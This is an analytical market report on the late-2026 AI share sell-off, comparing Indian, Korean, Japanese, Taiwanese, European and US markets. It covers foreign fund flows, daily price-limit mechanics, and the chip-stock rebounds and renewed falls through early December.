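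Smaller companies did worse. The Nifty Midcap 150 slipped 0.09% and the Nifty Smallcap 250 fell 0.85%, Business Standard reported. Most of India's data-centre suppliers are too small to affect the main indices. MTAR Technologies, which makes precision parts, was worth about Rs 168 billion that afternoon, or about 0.08% of the combined value of the Nifty 50 companies.

The rupee strengthened from 94.41 to 93.91 per dollar, which raised a dollar investor's gain on the Sensex that day from 2.2% to about 2.7%. In Seoul, the falling won had increased a dollar investor's losses.

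### The "anti-AI trade"

Nithin Kamath, chief executive of the Indian broker Zerodha, said Indian markets had been less volatile because they had no AI companies. He called this an "anti-AI trade" benefit, according to Business Today's *India bucks Asian market sell off as 'anti AI trade' gains traction* (2026).

The argument is partly that the Nifty contains no equivalent of Samsung or SK Hynix, so it could not suffer a direct loss like the KOSPI's. But that doesn't explain a gain of 2%, especially when companies outside the AI trade fell heavily in Seoul and Tokyo. Supporters add that global funds that sell AI shares have to put the money somewhere, and that India is a large market with few such shares.

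V Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, said on 16 November that India's status as a "non-AI play" was attracting foreign institutions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Government officials have reason to promote their own market, but fund flows fit his account. Foreign institutional investors, meaning funds based abroad, bought a record net Rs 460 billion ($4.9 billion) of Indian shares in the week of the sell-off.

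The table splits that week at Thursday's close, the last before New York's crash. It combines Business Standard's totals with the index levels above. Flows are net purchases in billions of rupees, and negative figures are net sales.

| | Foreign institutions | Domestic institutions | Sensex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | +322 | −182 | +6.5% |
| Friday | +137 | −60 | +2.2% |
| Whole week | +460 | −242 | +8.8% |

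Domestic institutions had never sold so much in a week. Other investors, such as households and company founders, must have sold the remaining Rs 218 billion or so. Prices rose anyway, which suggests that foreigners were willing to pay more for the shares.

This buying began before the crash in New York. Mumbai closed on Thursday before New York opened, and by then the Sensex had made about three-quarters of its gain for the week. Foreigners bought slightly more on Thursday (about Rs 150 billion, according to Firoz) than on Friday.

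The longer decline in AI shares, which began in mid-October, fits the timing better. IANS's *Early indications of FIIs turning towards Indian stock markets amid AI upheavals* (2026) described foreign funds returning on 1 November, two days before the US election. Axis Capital, an Indian investment bank, counted about $16 billion of foreign purchases between 16 October and late November, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's report on foreign buying (2026).

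Some of this money may have come directly from other Asian markets. On 6 November foreigners sold about $2.0 billion of Korean shares and bought about $1.5 billion of Indian ones. But daily totals don't identify the funds involved, so the sellers in Seoul may not have been the buyers in Mumbai. India received far less than foreigners had withdrawn from Taiwan since the start of October.

### Cheaper oil and short sellers

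Indian shares had other reasons to rise, and the most important was probably the fall in oil prices. Brent crude fell nearly 18% from its high on 30 October to the end of the following week, Business Standard reported. India imports most of its oil, so a lower price reduces its import bill, supports the rupee and slows inflation. The yield on India's 10-year government bond fell 0.23 percentage points over the week, its steepest weekly decline since 2019.

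IANS's *Nifty, Sensex post strongest weekly gains in over a year* (2026) also listed strong company results, car sales and tax receipts among the reasons for the rally. Investors hoped the US election would ease the conflict with Iran and soften American tariffs. Shai Coelho, founder of the derivatives trading firm Vtrender, attributed the rally mainly to the US midterm results and cheap oil, and did not link it to any one sector.

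Cheap oil helps explain why Indian shares rose, but it cannot explain why South Korean shares moved in the opposite direction, because South Korea and Japan also import nearly all their oil. India lacks large AI companies, so the sell-off did little to offset the benefit of cheaper oil.

Short sellers made the rise steeper. A short seller of Nifty futures profits if the index falls, and has to buy the futures back to close the position. During the week the futures rose 8.4% while the number of outstanding contracts fell 17.6%. If new investors had been betting on a rise, the number of contracts would normally have grown, so the drop in contracts suggests short sellers were buying to limit their losses. Foreign investors closed 103,315 Nifty contracts that week. Some of them had probably sold futures earlier to protect their Indian shares against a fall.

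The Nifty 50 companies gained Rs 14.83 trillion in market value during the week, about 32 times what foreigners spent on all Indian shares. In Seoul, modest net flows had also accompanied very large changes in market value.

### How long the buying lasted

By 20 November foreigners' purchases for the month had reached a record Rs 1.14 trillion, or about $12 billion. Most of the money went into financial companies, particularly large banks. The totals imply that buying slowed after the first week, from Rs 460 billion to an average of about Rs 340 billion in each of the next two weeks, although holidays shortened the trading time. Prokerala's *FPI buying in Indian markets a structural shift away from AI-related stocks* (2026), another IANS report, said instead that the buying had been gaining momentum.

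Economists disagreed more about how long the inflow would last than about its cause. Carlos Casanova of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée thought it could bring foreign investors back after a two-year absence, according to Free Press Journal's *India Draws Foreign Flows, AI Sell-Off Spurs Market Rotation* (2026). Cameron Systermans of the consultancy Marsh thought its duration was uncertain.

A second crash in New York was a harder test of the anti-AI argument. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI शेयरों में मचा हाहाकार!* that the Nasdaq Composite lost more than 5% on Friday 20 November. On Monday 23 November the Sensex fell 1,484 points, according to a Free Press Journal headline, or about 1.8% from its level the previous Friday. Indian shares rose after the first crash and fell after the second, although India had no more large AI companies on 6 November than on 23 November.

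Profit-taking may explain the difference. According to The New Indian Express' *Sensex surges 898 points, Nifty reclaims 25,800* (2026), the Sensex had already risen 12.7% in November by the 20th. Foreigners also had more Indian bank shares to sell than they had three weeks earlier. India's lack of AI companies limits the direct damage from a fall in AI shares but doesn't guarantee that foreign money will keep arriving.

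### Why IT-services shares rose

The Nifty IT index, which covers companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, was up more than 1% on Friday morning, according to Business Today's *Global AI selloff* (2026). These companies write and maintain software for clients, many of them American. Investors often see them as businesses that AI could hurt rather than as suppliers to the AI industry.

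IT-services companies earn much of their revenue by charging for their employees' time. If a client's own staff can use AI to write and test software, the client may pay for fewer hours. Investors may take a fall in AI shares as a sign that AI will spread more slowly, which would leave IT-services companies with more work for longer. Indian traders call buying IT-services shares for this reason the "reverse AI trade".

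The next table compares the Nifty IT index or its member companies with AI shares abroad. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). The others come from Business Today's *Infosys, Wipro, other IT stocks fall* (2026), Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stocks* (2026), Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Mphasis shares climb as IT stocks see selective buying* (2026) and Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stock* (2026).

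| Date | AI shares abroad | Indian IT services |
|---|---|---|
| October | Nasdaq Composite −5.3% | Nifty IT +18.06% |
| 6 November | Nasdaq Composite −5.5% overnight | Nifty IT up more than 1% |
| 18 November | Worries eased after strong Nvidia results | Infosys and Wipro fell |
| 20 November | Heavy selling | Nifty IT up more than 1% |
| 25 November | Chip shares fell in Tokyo | TCS +2.26%, Infosys +2.19% |
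| 1 December | Recovering | Nifty IT down more than 1% |

The pattern is consistent, but journalists are more likely to write about it on days when it holds. October's figure avoids that problem because it covers a whole month, though many Indian companies report results in October, which could also have moved their shares.

The reasoning behind the trade is also weaker for this sell-off than for some others, because a pause in building data centres planned for 2028 would not take away the AI tools that clients already use. Some buyers may simply have been fund managers who wanted to stay invested in technology and switched from chipmakers to cheaper companies.

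Currency movements don't explain the rise in IT shares on 6 November. Indian IT companies earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees, so a stronger rupee normally reduces their profits.

IT-services shares contributed little to the main indices' gains. They make up roughly a tenth of the Nifty, so a 1% rise in these shares adds about 0.1 percentage points to the index.

### What the exposed companies supply

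Seven of the ten Indian small-company shares that gained most over the previous year had links to the US data-centre boom, according to *Indian Smallcap AI Winners Face Valuation Test as US Enthusiasm Cools* (Lukka and Palande, 2026). The companies differ widely in what they sell and how much of it goes to the United States.

**Optical fibre.** Sterlite Technologies and HFCL make the glass fibre and cable that carry data between computers and between buildings. AI data centres need a lot of it because thousands of processors exchange data while they work on the same task. Lukka and Palande reported that both companies had won large orders from hyperscalers. Sterlite also supplies rural and business networks, and HFCL sells to telecoms operators and the armed forces, so a pause in US data-centre building would threaten only part of their sales. Shares in both companies fell 5% on 6 November.

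**Parts for power systems.** MTAR makes precision components for fuel cells, nuclear plants and aircraft. Its largest customer has long been Bloom Energy, an American company whose fuel cells generate electricity on site for data centres and other buildings. Bloom has usually provided about half of MTAR's sales or more, so MTAR probably depends more on one US customer than the fibre makers do. MTAR's shares also fell 5% on 6 November.

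E2E Networks and ESDS Software run cloud and data-centre services, and Netweb Technologies builds servers. They sell mainly to customers in India, so a ban on new data centres in Texas would not cancel their orders. Their shares still fell when AI shares dropped abroad. On 2 November E2E fell by its 5% limit for the second session in a row and ESDS lost more than 3%, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Fall Up To 5% As Nasdaq Sell-Off Hits E2E Networks*. All three fell again on 23 November, by up to 5%.

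Black Box, which installs networks and equipment in data centres, earns most of its revenue in North America, but its shares fell only a little over 1% on 2 November. If investors had been selling according to US sales alone, its shares should have fallen further than E2E's. Investors seem to have sold the companies they associated most closely with AI, much as investors in Hong Kong sold Zhipu and MiniMax.

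Welspun Corp makes large steel pipes for oil, gas and water, and has a factory in Arkansas. It is indirectly linked to AI because data centres increase demand for electricity, some of which comes from gas-fired power stations that need pipelines. Its shares fell 15% in the month to 18 November.

### How a lower circuit works

Indian exchanges limit how far most shares can move in a day, usually to 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% above or below the previous close. Traders call the bottom of this range the lower circuit. Unlike South Korea's circuit breaker, it applies to a single share and doesn't stop trading. Investors can still trade at the limit price, but not below it. Shares with their own futures contracts, including those of India's largest companies, don't have a fixed limit. Exchanges often set narrow limits for smaller companies' shares after sharp price swings.

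HFCL shares fell 5% on Friday, from Thursday's close of Rs 221 to Rs 209.95, the lowest price allowed that day, Business Today reported in *Sterlite, HFCL, MTAR Technologies shares hit lower circuits of 5% each* (2026).

A share at its lower circuit may still be too expensive for buyers. If investors had decided that HFCL was worth 12% less, or about Rs 194.50, few would have bought at Friday's limit of Rs 209.95, and sellers would have had to wait. The price could have dropped to about Rs 199.45 on the next trading day and would have reached Rs 194.50 only the day after. Friday's reported loss would have been less than half of the full fall.

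The lowest possible price after *n* sessions with a 5% limit is:

lowest price = starting price × 0.95ⁿ

| Sessions | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |

Under the daily price limits on Sterlite and HFCL, a fall as large as AMD's 17.3% loss in New York on 5 November would have taken four sessions. Hong Kong has no such limits, and the fibre maker YOFC fell 10.46% there on 6 November, about twice as much as the two Indian companies. Investors may have been just as keen to sell Sterlite and HFCL, but the limits kept their shares from falling further that day.

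MTAR's shares come closest to showing a fall spread over several days. In the next table, the prices for 2 November come from Business Standard's *HFCL, MTAR Technologies, Sterlite Tech shares hit 5% lower circuits* (2026), and those for 6 November come from Business Today. The closes for 30 October, and for Sterlite and MTAR on 5 November, are calculated from the limit prices.

| | 30 October close | 2 November limit | 5 November close | 6 November limit | Change from 30 October |
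|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAR | Rs 6,837 | Rs 6,495.35 | Rs 5,737 | Rs 5,449.75 | −20.3% |
| Sterlite | Rs 828 | Rs 786.25 | Rs 757 | Rs 719.15 | −13.1% |
| HFCL | Rs 231 | Rs 219.75 | Rs 221 | Rs 209.95 | −9.2% |

MTAR lost 20.3% in five sessions, close to the maximum of 22.6% possible under a 5% daily limit. It closed at Rs 6,310.85 on Tuesday and fell as low as Rs 6,000.50 on Wednesday, according to Business Today's *Sterlite Technologies, MTAR Technologies shares fall 5% each* (2026). Friday's 5% loss was about a quarter of the week's decline.

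A share that hits its limit may not have further to fall. HFCL closed on Thursday slightly above Monday's limit price, so either it would have fallen little more than 5% on Monday without the limit, or buyers had since changed their minds.

Exchanges use price limits, like trading halts, to calm investors. In *Price Limit Performance* (1997), Kenneth Kim and S. Ghon Rhee studied Tokyo, which also limits daily moves, and compared shares that hit their limits with others that came close. Shares that hit the limit were more likely to keep moving in the same direction the next day, and they stayed volatile for longer. These findings fit the view that limits delay price changes more than they prevent them.

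### Losses through November

The suppliers' shares began falling before the US election. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3% on 30 October, and on Monday 2 November Sterlite, HFCL and MTAR all hit their lower circuits (the maximum fall allowed in a day) while the Sensex was up about 1%. Business Standard reported that the three were by then 22–25% below their October highs. They had also hit their 5% limits on 16 September (Business Standard, *HFCL, Sterlite Tech, HEG, MTAR Technologies locked in 5% lower circuits*, 2026), so such a fall was not unusual for them.

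HFCL's shares fell 29% in the month to 18 November. The table shows the companies that fell, with figures from Business Standard's *AI sell-off hits Indian smallcaps* (2026).

| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| HFCL | −29% | +159% |
| Sterlite Technologies | −27% | +481% |
| E2E Networks | −24% | +96% |
| MTAR Technologies | −17% | +130% |
| Welspun Corp | −15% | +145% |
| Netweb Technologies | −11% | +29% |

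The Nasdaq Composite fell 7.5% over the same month. Lukka and Palande reported that Indian AI-linked shares had become more closely correlated with the index. Part of the increase in correlation may only reflect larger swings in New York, a bias that Forbes and Rigobon corrected for.

Analysts warned that share prices had risen too far and could fall if US spending declined. MTAR, for example, expected revenue to grow 80% in the year to March 2027, but by 2 November its share price had risen 171% since the start of 2026. If profits grew as fast as revenue, investors were paying about 50% more for each rupee of profit in the year to March 2027 than they had paid in January for each rupee of the previous year's profit. By 6 November that premium had shrunk to about 26%. Investors may have had good reason to pay it if they expected rapid growth to continue beyond March 2027, but a pause in US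 building threatened that later growth.

Shares that had already risen steeply seem to have fallen most where investors also saw a close connection to AI. Sansera Engineering, which makes precision parts mainly for vehicles and aircraft, had gained 197% in a year, more than any company in the table except Sterlite. Business Standard counted it among the companies exposed to US data centres, yet its shares rose 13% in the month. Acutaas Chemicals, another company in that group, rose 22.5%. Both have large businesses outside data centres.

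The case for holding these shares is that much of the demand for the companies' products comes from India. Telecoms companies are still extending broadband there, and Indian businesses and government bodies want computing power inside the country. This domestic demand should protect sales at Netweb and E2E better than at MTAR, but it protected their share prices less reliably. Netweb's shares fell least of the six, but E2E's fell further than MTAR's.

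Sterlite continued to fall after 18 November. It closed at Rs 577.20 on 25 November, 45% below its record intraday high of Rs 1,054.45 on 7 October, according to Business Today's *Sterlite Technologies* (2026). The next day, Business Today's *AI theme stocks* (2026) put the loss at 41%, because it measured from the highest closing price, Rs 1,019, and the shares had recovered slightly. Even after the fall, the shares were worth about 5.6 times their price at the start of the year.

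## The partial rebound in chip stocks and the weeks after it

US chip shares rose on Friday 6 November and regained about 30% of what they had lost the day before. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed 4.21% higher, according to 樊 (2026), in *科技股反攻！资金抄底芯片光通信板块爆发，AMD大涨超11%，原油创六年最大周跌幅*. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.09% to 24,579.42 but remained in a correction. The S&P 500 rose only 0.31%, and the Dow fell another 0.46%.

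The largest gains came early. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) reported that the chip index was up 6.8% and AMD 13% shortly after 10 a.m. in New York. By about 10:30 the index was up only 3.3%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅回落至3.3%，盘中一度上涨6.6%* (2026).

### How much of the loss came back

A share that falls 10%, from $100 to $90, must rise 11.1% to get back to $100, because the rise starts from a lower price. Simply dividing the second day's gain by the first day's fall therefore overstates the recovery. The correct calculation is:

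share of loss regained = (1 − fall) × rise ÷ fall

The chip index fell 12.25% on Thursday and rose 4.21% on Friday, regaining about 30% of the points it had lost. It ended Friday about 8.6% below Wednesday's close.

The next table applies the formula to closing figures from 樊, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points in Tech Rebound* and International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026).

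| | 5 November | 6 November | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −9.8% | +6.3% | about 58% |
| AMD | −17.3% | +11.04% | about 53% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −12.25% | +4.21% | about 30% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | +2.78% | about 27% |
| Micron | −17.46% | +5.1% | about 24% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | +1.09% | about 19% |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | +0.31% | about 7% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −3.4% | −0.46% | none |

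Midday figures make the recovery look much stronger. EconoTimes compared the index's 6.8% morning gain with a fall of 11.48% on Thursday, although the index had closed 12.25% lower that day. By EconoTimes's figures, chip shares had regained about half of their loss.

The share of losses recovered depends just as much on the starting date. CoreWeave had already fallen about 10% on Wednesday, and it regained only about 27% of its two-day loss. The chip index had closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Friday's rise recovered about 9% of the loss since then.

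Few shares outside technology took part in the rebound. If Nvidia made up about 7% of the S&P 500, its rise alone added about 0.19 percentage points to the index, more than half of the total gain.

### Why chip shares rose

樊 attributed the rebound to investors who bought at lower prices once the Nasdaq Composite was in a correction. AMD's rise is consistent with that, since the stock had fallen 17.3% and then gained the most of any large chipmaker. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, gained 13.58%, and Intel and TSMC each rose more than 6%.

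But Sandisk, which had lost 22% on Thursday, regained little more than 2% on Friday, and the disk-drive makers Seagate and Western Digital fell again. Investors seem to have been more willing to return to processors and optical parts than to memory and storage. That was a poor sign for Seoul, where two memory makers dominate the index.

The US jobs report that day was also much better than forecast. The economy added 165,000 jobs, while economists had expected 59,000 according to Kiplinger, or 70,000 according to 樊. Unemployment fell from 4.2% to 4.1%.

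The jobs report probably did more to limit the rebound than to start it. Good economic news should have helped most companies, but it also made a rise in interest rates more likely. Futures prices implied a 78% chance of a rise in December, up from 67% on Thursday, and the 10-year Treasury yield rose to 4.86%. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away, which particularly hurts AI shares. If the report had been the main cause of the rebound, banks and industrial companies should have gained at least as much as chipmakers, and the Dow should have risen.

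Reports that Microsoft planned to use fewer neoclouds, the companies that rent out AI chips, also weighed on technology shares that day, Kiplinger wrote. Neoclouds would lose business under such a plan, but the effect on chipmakers would depend on Microsoft's reason for it. Chip sales would fall if Microsoft wanted less computing power, but if it wanted to own more of its computers, chipmakers would sell to Microsoft instead of to the neoclouds.

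The share prices don't fit that worry well. The Microsoft news threatened CoreWeave most, since Microsoft has long been its largest customer, yet CoreWeave rose 6.3% while Microsoft slipped 1.0%. The reports had appeared before trading began in Seoul on Friday, so some investors may have expected worse by the time New York opened. Others may have been buying ahead of CoreWeave's results the following week. The news may still have held the rebound back.

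### A buying opportunity or a warning

Keith Lerner of Truist, who had called the week's swings a knee-jerk reaction, thought the sell-off might have given many investors a longer-term opportunity to buy. He still saw AI as the main theme of the bull market. Stuart Clark, a portfolio manager at the British investment firm Quilter, said the size of the falls showed how much US indices now depended on a few technology and chip companies.

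The two views are compatible. Lerner was judging whether AI companies would earn enough over several years, while Clark was describing how much an investor could lose in the meantime.

Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said the Federal Reserve might still refrain from a December rate rise if the AI sell-off deepened. That would give borrowers such as the neoclouds some relief on interest rates when their shares were under most pressure.

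On Monday, Citigroup withdrew its positive ratings on US shares and the global technology sector because of the uncertainty, and raised its rating on European shares outside Britain, according to trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 steigt um 1,9 Prozent* (2026).

### How far the rebound spread on 9 November

Asian investors could not respond to Friday's rebound until Monday 9 November. The table shows how much of Friday's loss each market had regained by Monday's close. The new figures come from trend.at, Park, Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks rebound on dip-buying* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s Taiex Gains 4.94% After Fund Authorizes Possible Support* (2026).

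| Index | 6 November | 9 November | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiex | −4.51% | +4.94% | about 105% |
| FTSE 100 | −1.01% | +1.02% | about 100% |
| DAX | −1.92% | +1.73% | about 88% |
| Topix | −5.90% | +2.97% | about 47% |
| Nikkei 225 | −5.96% | +2.33% | about 37% |
| KOSPI | −6.02% | −0.81% | none |

In Seoul, the KOSPI was up 1.66% late on Monday morning, with SK Hynix up 4.15% and Samsung up 2.97%, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks move up late Monday morning on chip rebound* (2026). By the close, SK Hynix was up just 0.35% and Samsung 0.64%, and the index had fallen to 5,018.85. At the weights estimated for Friday, the two chipmakers added about 0.2 percentage points to the index, so the other shares together must have fallen about 1.9%.

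Foreign investors sold a net 658 billion won of shares, less than a quarter of Friday's total. But households, who had bought on each of the four days of heavy losses in August, October and November, sold a net 511 billion won. Institutions were again the main buyers. One analyst cited by Park expected the market to move sideways rather than recover quickly.

Taiwan's Taiex regained all of Friday's loss on Monday. The committee that runs the National Financial Stabilization Fund, a state fund that can buy shares to steady the market, had authorised its executive secretary to step in if needed. That may have encouraged buyers, but TSMC would probably have lifted the index anyway, because its US-listed receipts had risen more than 6% on Friday. A 6% rise in its Taipei shares would have added about 2.6 percentage points to the Taiex, just over half of Monday's gain.

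In Tokyo, Advantest and Tokyo Electron were among the shares that lifted the Nikkei most, Xinhua reported, but buying was broad, and the Topix recovered more than the Nikkei. Some analysts called the rebound "weak" because the outlook for technology shares had become uncertain.

The FTSE 100 closed at 10,782.87, almost exactly where it had been on Thursday evening. Banks and defence companies led the rise in European shares (The Irish Times, *European shares climb as banks and defence stocks lead rally*, 2026). Much cheaper oil also helped.

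European investors also had the advantage of being able to trade while chip shares in New York rose again. Shortly before 11 a.m. in New York, the Philadelphia index stood at 9,958.16, up more than 6% for the day, 每日经济新闻 reported. By then it had regained about three-quarters of its 5 November loss. Seoul caught up on Tuesday, when the KOSPI rose 4.39%, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI’s Tuesday Close Reaches 5,239.13 After a 4.39% Rise* (2026). The KOSPI had then regained a little over half of Friday's loss.

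The recovery continued in other markets. On 11 November the Taiex closed at 44,257.15 (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Add 1,545 Points to Close at 44,257.15 Wednesday*, 2026), having made up about 83% of the previous week's loss. The DAX closed at 26,662.77, less than 30 points below its record of 5 November (Haberler's *Teknoloji hisselerinin desteğiyle Avrupa borsaları günü yükselişle kapattı*, 2026).

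### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

During Monday morning's rally, Nvidia's shares were down 3.87%, while AMD's were up 10.84% and those of Broadcom, which designs AI chips for large customers, were up 8.61%. Nvidia had opened an internal investigation into reports about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Philadelphia index limits the weight of its largest members, so it could rise strongly even while Nvidia, the most valuable chipmaker, fell. Some of the rebound in chip shares therefore came from money moving from Nvidia to its competitors.

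Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November, after a relationship with a Chinese technology executive had raised national-security concerns in the United States. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Nvidia lost just under $600 billion of market value that week, according to an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror, *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). The 9.3% fall in its shares on 5 November had probably cost it around $450 billion.

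Investors quickly changed their minds about who would gain from the resignation. AMD rose on Thursday but fell 8.75% on Friday, erasing the gain. Broadcom fell 4.8%, and CoreWeave also fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quoted Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, calling the resignation a "short-term death blow to the industry". He argued that Nvidia would stop lending to its customers and guaranteeing their debts.

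If Hayes was right, some data centres would lack money even where governors gave them permits. The IMF had warned in October about deals in which AI companies finance their own customers. Hayes may have overstated the danger, since a new chief executive would also want to sell chips. But a customer that relied on an Nvidia guarantee could hardly be sure of getting another while the company had a temporary leader.

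Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. The 10-year Treasury yield rose from 4.86% to about 5.14% in the week to 13 November, and traders put the chance of a December rate rise at almost 87%. Yields had fallen during the 5 November crash, so interest rates are a more plausible cause of the mid-November falls than of that crash.

Even so, the main US indices ended the week higher. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 25,136.27 and had regained about 58% of its 5 November loss. It was the index's first weekly gain in five weeks.

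### The renewed falls

Over the next two weeks, markets lost those gains and then recovered some of them. The Nikkei had closed on Friday 13 November at 61,142, slightly above its level before the 6 November crash. Tokyo was the first market to fall again, with the Nikkei losing 2.42% on Monday and another 1.34% on Tuesday. Analysts cited in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end lower, Nikkei falls below 60,000* (2026) linked Monday's fall partly to Huang's departure. News On Japan's *Japan Stocks Extend Sharp Selloff as Nikkei Falls Below 59,000* also cited tighter US limits on chip exports and weaker growth in Japan.

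Nvidia's quarterly results interrupted the sell-off only briefly. Its revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, and it forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter. Seoul shares rose 2% on Wednesday 18 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks rebound 2% after Nvidia earnings* (2026), but the S&P 500 fell the same day.

On Thursday 19 November the S&P 500 lost 2%, extending to six days a losing streak that began the day Huang resigned. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% to close at 23,879.20, below its close on the day of the crash two weeks earlier. The Associated Press reported in *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026) that more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, and cited worries that the AI boom might be over.

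Quarterly results could not easily settle those worries. Nvidia's sales reflect its customers' recent orders, but investors wanted to know whether those customers would earn enough from AI to keep ordering. Investors were still buying shares in some AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public that week at $83 a share, and the price reached $115 on the first day.

Friday 20 November was almost as bad as 5 November. Figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) imply that the Nasdaq Composite fell about 5.3% to 22,617.73. That left it about 18% below its October record. Investors who bought the index at the close on 5 November, expecting a rebound, had lost 7%.

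### The return of Huang and the week to 27 November

Nvidia surprised investors by reinstating Huang as chief executive, and AI shares rallied on Monday 23 November but fell again over the next two days. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% but closed only 0.3% lower, even though a new report had raised worries about inflation and President Trump was planning to escalate the trade war.

European markets had closed before most of that recovery. Seoul shares also fell steeply on Wednesday, hours before New York opened, and recovered only slightly on Thursday, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares slightly rebound amid AI uncertainties* (2026). A headline in the Korean newspaper 이데일리 put the KOSPI in the 4,700s on Wednesday, at least 5% below its close on 6 November.

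US shares rose again on Friday 27 November, a shortened session after Thanksgiving. Shortly before noon the S&P 500 was up 1.5% and on track for its best week in three years, according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *Stocks rise and keep Wall Street on track* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite was up 2%, which implies a level of about 24,060. It was still about 1% below its close on 5 November and more than 4% below its level of 13 November, so Huang's return had evidently not removed all the doubts that grew while he was away.

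### Where prices stood in early December

The table tracks the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index from its level at the time of the October record. The December figures come from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). The level for 6 November is calculated from that day's percentage gain.

| Close | Level | Compared with 6 October | Compared with 4 November |
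|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | | +28.7% |
| 3 November | 10,600.40 | −19.8% | +3.2% |
| 4 November | 10,268.65 | −22.3% | |
| 5 November | 9,011.14 | −31.8% | −12.2% |
| 6 November | about 9,390 | −29.0% | −8.6% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −36.4% | −18.1% |
| 1 December | 9,883.19 | −25.2% | −3.8% |
| 2 December | 9,626.80 | −27.2% | −6.3% |

By 2 December chip shares had regained about half of what they lost on 5 November. They would still have had to rise 37% to return to their level of 6 October, but they were 35.9% higher than at the start of the year.

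Lerner's buying opportunity had produced modest gains by 2 December. An investor who bought the chip index at the close on 5 November was down 6.7% on 20 November but up 6.8% on 2 December. One who waited until the close on 6 November was up about 2.5% on 2 December. These gains are small given how much the index swung over the month, and they depend heavily on the dates chosen, since the index fell 2.59% on 2 December alone.

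Tokyo had recovered more of its loss. The Nikkei closed at 59,944.73 on Friday 4 December, having regained about 69% of its 6 November fall, and the Topix had regained about 90% of its own. But Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end lower amid AI investment concerns* (2026) reported that investors had become more pessimistic about AI shares again late that week after a series of negative developments. The Nikkei fell another 0.54% on Monday 7 December.
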